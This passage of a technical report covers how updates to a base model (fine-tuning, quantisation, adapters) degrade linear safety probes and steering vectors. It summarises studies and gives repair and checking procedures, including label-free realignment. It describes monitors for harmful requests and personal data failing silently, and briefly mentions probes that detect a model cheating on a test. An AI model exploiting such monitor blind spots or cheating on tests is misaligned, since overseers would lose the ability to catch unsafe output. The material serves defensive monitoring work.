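Quantisation methods aim to preserve a model's output, which Duan suggests also keeps the hidden states nearly the same, but fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the adapter into the base model made no difference, so keeping adapters separate doesn't protect a company's probes while the adapters are switched on. The QLoRA row covers only a refusal adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of adapter, so part of the extra damage Duan attributes to QLoRA may come from what the adapters learned.

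The monitors also differed greatly:

| Monitor | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 |
| High-stakes requests | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 |
| Refusal | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 |

These figures include quantisation, which did little harm, so they understate the risk from fine-tuning. Quantisation can account for at most 16 of the personal-data monitor's 360 large drops, so after fine-tuning alone, the monitor's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at least 82% of cells. Duan suggests that personal data, such as a phone number in an otherwise ordinary sentence, is a narrow feature that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates had also trained the models to handle personal data differently. But training on refusals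 left the refusal monitor fairly stable, so the purpose of an update doesn't reliably predict which monitor it will damage.

The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, while its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 points. A company that checks only AUC could miss this drop in recall. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate depends on one or two of them.

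The percentages are also less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. The cells cover only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, repeated across layers and training samples, and the merged adapters nearly duplicated the separate ones. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough that this hardly affects the comparison, but another company's rate after fine-tuning could easily be 20% or 80%.

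All the main results come from probes on the last token of the prompt. In a smaller check of 12 cells, probes on the model's reply lost 0.082 AUC, versus 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Monitors that read replies may therefore degrade faster after the base model changes.

### Repairing a probe without labels

When Duan retrained 42 probes on the updated models' hidden states, the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. The information was still in the hidden states, as in the rotation example, which suggested a repair that needs no labels.

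Before an update, engineers run a set of messages through the model and store the hidden states, h. Afterwards they run the same messages through the updated model to get new hidden states, h′. They then look for a matrix A that turns each new state back into the old one, for example by minimising

Σ ‖Ah′ − h‖²

over all the messages. The old probe reads Ah′ in place of h′. In the rotation example, a message that used to give (2, 0) now gives (1, 1.73), and one that gave (0, 1) now gives (−0.87, 0.5). These two pairs are enough to determine A, whose rows are (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). It rotates everything back by 60 degrees.

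With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, multiplying by A takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for the probe. Engineers can avoid this with a linear probe, because

w · (Ah′) = (Aᵀw) · h′

They compute Aᵀw once and use it as the probe's new weights. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.87), the weights a newly trained probe would have.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe hadn't lost enough to need repair, and realignment fixed all of the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered only half the lost AUC, but most recovered much more. Personal-data probes started at an AUC of 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan deliberately paired old hidden states with new ones from different messages, the probes got worse, so the repair depends on correct pairing.

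A supplier that has kept its labelled messages may not need realignment. Whether a message is about the lawsuit doesn't depend on the model, so the supplier can run its old training set through the new model and fit a new probe in minutes. Realignment is more useful when the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test, because an updated model may behave differently and people would have to label its output again. It also helps when several probes read the same layer, because one matrix can repair them all.

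Duan's evidence comes from linear probes on models with 2 and 7 billion weights, using updates that didn't change the number of layers or the length of the hidden state. A new generation of a model may change both.

### Describing messages by angles

Another way to cope with rotation is to build a probe that rotation can't affect. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* replaces each hidden state with a list of its angles to the hidden states of several hundred reference texts, called anchors:

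angle = arccos( h · a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖) )

Rotating the hidden states of the message and the anchor together doesn't change the angle between them. The list of angles also has the same length for every model, whatever the size of its hidden states, so engineers can move a probe to a new model after running the anchors through that model once. Bakker and Louizos join the hidden states from all layers before measuring the angles, so they don't need to match layers between models.

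Ordinary probes did no better than guessing when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose hidden states have the same length. Angle-based probes transferred well between the same two models. They also held up better than ordinary probes when the researchers repeated Duan's experiment by fine-tuning two Qwen models on refusals.

On a set of harmful requests called BeaverTails, angle-based probes averaged an AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on another of the same six models. On models from families outside that group, they scored between 0.575 and 0.792, though these estimates are noisy because few of those models' replies were unsafe. Transferred probes that predict whether a mathematics solution will be correct scored 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the model did contain the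 information, but the angle-based method failed to transfer the rule for reading it. The supplier could use a transferred probe as a stopgap on the day it changes models, but it would need labelled messages to check whether the probe worked.

### Steering vectors on a new version

A stale probe gives wrong scores, and a stale steering vector pushes replies in the wrong direction. Suppose the supplier's calmness vector is (3, 0) and an update rotates the hidden states by 60 degrees. Calmness now lies along (1.5, 2.6), so the old vector gives only half the intended push and also moves the hidden states in an unrelated direction. After a rotation of 120 degrees, the old vector would make replies more irritable.

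*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports such reversals between copies of small models trained from different random starting weights. Vectors transferred cleanly if they lay in directions that shared input and output weights held in place, and reversed if they lay mostly in directions that were free to rotate. The paper proposes fitting a rotation from one batch of hidden states and applying it to the vector before transfer. It also predicts reversal for any pair of independently trained large models, which is a bold extrapolation from Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million weights. A random rotation in thousands of dimensions would leave a vector nearly at a right angle to its old direction, which should usually make the vector useless rather than reverse it.

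Versions of one model that share an ancestor match the supplier's situation more closely. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematics, then moved them between the base, instruction-following and mathematics versions of the same model. The table shows the gain from the moved vectors as a fraction of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors.

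| Moved from → to | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruction | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 | not available |
| Mathematics → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | not available |
| Instruction → mathematics | 0.21 | 0.05 | not available |
| Mathematics → instruction | 0.31 | −0.34 | not available |

The average over the 14 moves is 0.37. Vectors moved best from a base model to the instruction-following version, but one move made the receiving model worse than with no vector. Part of the benefit may also be easier to transfer than a tone of voice. In a separate experiment on Qwen's mathematics version, a vector at the last layer worked largely by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about 75% of the vector's gain.

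*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a way to transfer a vector v to a larger model in the same family, whose hidden states have a different length. It involves learning a map between the two models and using it to convert v to Av + p. The supplier would rarely need any of these techniques for a vector that is a difference of averages, because it can compute a new one by running the original pairs of calm and irritable replies through the new model. This takes about as much work as fitting a rotation. Transfer is mainly worth trying for vectors that took a long time to train.

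### The same prompt on a different model

A written prompt doesn't depend on a model's hidden states, so it works as input to any model, but it may not help the new one. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles. They took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it, unchanged, on the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

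The prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, improved all seven other models. The gains ranged from 0.18 percentage points, about one puzzle out of 559, to 3.10 points. The largest gain raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than any optimiser had achieved on that model directly. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts by their scores on the same puzzles, so the results may be slightly inflated.

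*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much a company loses by keeping an old prompt. They tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks and tested them on two other models.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt tuned for DeepSeek-V3 | Prompt tuned for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9% | 85.2% | not tested |
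| GPT-4.1 | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

On GPT-4.1, the transferred prompts gave less than a third of the gain from a fresh search. In recognising shapes from drawing instructions, the transferred prompt scored 52% and a fresh one 94.5%. On another task, the transferred prompt lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 82.5%.

How well a prompt transfers to another model may depend on what the prompt contains. *APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts for separating overlapping conversations in a group chat. Some runs changed the task instructions and others changed how the software laid out the chat. On Qwen3.5-9B, the new layouts helped with all four ways of posing the task, while the new instructions didn't always help. On Gemma-4-12B, the instructions helped in every case where the optimiser had changed them, but most of the new layouts did worse than the starting prompt. Each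 setting had only one optimisation run, so this evidence is tentative.

A large gain on one model is therefore poor evidence that a prompt will help the next model. Searching for a new prompt can be cheap. Lesort and colleagues spent about $800 on 141 optimisation runs and the related tests, or under $6 a run. A search can also be slow if it makes many model calls, and Takada and colleagues allowed 100,000 for each search.

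### Apple's rule for adapters

Apple lets developers train LoRA adapters for the language model built into its devices. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* says developers must train a separate adapter for each version of its training toolkit, because each toolkit contains the model for a particular range of operating systems. An app that supports several ranges needs several adapters, each about 160 megabytes. Apple also tells developers to create a standard evaluation, including a safety check, that they can repeat for every adapter on every model version. It recommends trying ordinary prompts first, partly because retraining adapters takes work.

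Retraining may take hours instead of days or weeks, according to *Training Custom Adapters*, a guide for developers. The bigger risk turned out to be Apple withdrawing the feature. Its last toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of its operating systems. When a developer asked for a new one in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's forum, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that version. The adapter file is useless on the new system, but a developer who kept the training examples could use them to train a different model or optimise a prompt.

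### A maintenance procedure

The supplier should prepare for an update while it still has the old model, because some of what it needs will disappear with that model. For each part, it should record the exact model version and precision, which adapters were on, the standing instructions, the layer, the threshold and the test results. It should keep the training examples and a labelled test set that nobody uses for training. It should also store the current model's hidden states for a few thousand ordinary messages, which it will need for realignment. For prompts, it should save each answer as well as the average score.

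| Change | Probes | Steering vectors | Adapters and soft prompts | Written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored at lower precision | Spot check | Spot check | Spot check | Spot check |
| Another adapter switched on or merged | Full test, then realign or retrain | Full test, then recompute | Test alone and together | Full test |
| New version with the same layers | Full test, then realign or retrain | Recompute and test | Retrain and test | Compare with a plain instruction |
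| Different model | Retrain | Recompute and test | Retrain and test | Compare with a plain instruction |

Duan's results directly support only the first two entries under probes. The other entries extrapolate cautiously from the evidence on steering vectors, adapters and prompts.

A full test of a probe should measure recall and false positives at the threshold in use, as well as AUC. If the probe performs worse than before, the supplier can retrain it on the old examples when their labels still apply, and realign it when they don't. Either way, the supplier then needs to set a new threshold using fresh harmless messages. If a realigned probe still doesn't perform well enough, the supplier should retrain it with new labels.

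The supplier should discard a part if the new model does at least as well without it, either alone or with a plain instruction. For example, a newer model may already stay calm with a shouting customer, so the calmness vector would add only side effects. Engineers can easily forget this test because they tend to compare a part with its own earlier results.

A company with hundreds of monitors may not have time to test them all immediately after an update. Duan trained a model to predict which probes' performance would drop most, using only information available before the update. When only 30% of cells could be checked, using the model's ranking to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. But the model was hardly better than a lookup table at predicting results for a base model that wasn't in its training data.

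Changes in how often a probe flags live traffic can also reveal a problem, without any labeled data. If the lawsuit probe normally flags 500 of 50,000 daily messages, a jump to 4,600 on the day after an update, as in the 60-degree example, almost certainly means the probe is broken. A sudden drop to no flags is just as suspicious, though customers are less likely to complain about it.

### What rechecking does to the saving

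Suppose the supplier has ten parts on one base model and updates the model four times a year, which means 40 checks a year. The following figures are illustrative. Each check takes 8 hours, half the parts are stale (about Duan's rate after fine-tuning), and each repair takes 4 hours. The alternatives are to retrain ten separate copies of the model, at the equivalent of 40 hours each, or one copy that handles all ten jobs, at 100 hours.

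| Hours per year | Ten attached parts | Ten retrained copies | One copy for all ten jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair or retraining | 80 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Checking each job | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Total | 400 | 1,920 | 720 |

Retrained copies need the same checks, so including checking time doesn't change the number of hours saved. It does lower the percentage saved, from 95% to 79% compared with ten copies and from 80% to 44% compared with one. If every part went stale at every update, as could happen when the supplier switches to an unrelated model, repairs would double to 160 hours and the saving compared with one copy would fall to 33%.

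Parts that work on the same reply also need testing together. Ten parts form 45 pairs, so at 2 hours per pair, four rounds of tests take another 360 hours. A single copy that does all ten jobs at once needs similar tests, so the totals rise to 760 and 1,080 hours and the saving falls to 30%.

Most of the remaining work is checking, so faster repairs would save little time, and automating the checks would save much more. If each of the 40 checks took 1 hour instead of 8, and the parts never worked on the same reply, the totals would be 120 hours for the attached parts and 440 for the single copy, a saving of 73%. This is realistic for probes, since software can score labelled messages overnight. Steering vectors and adapters will save less, because somebody still has to read the replies.
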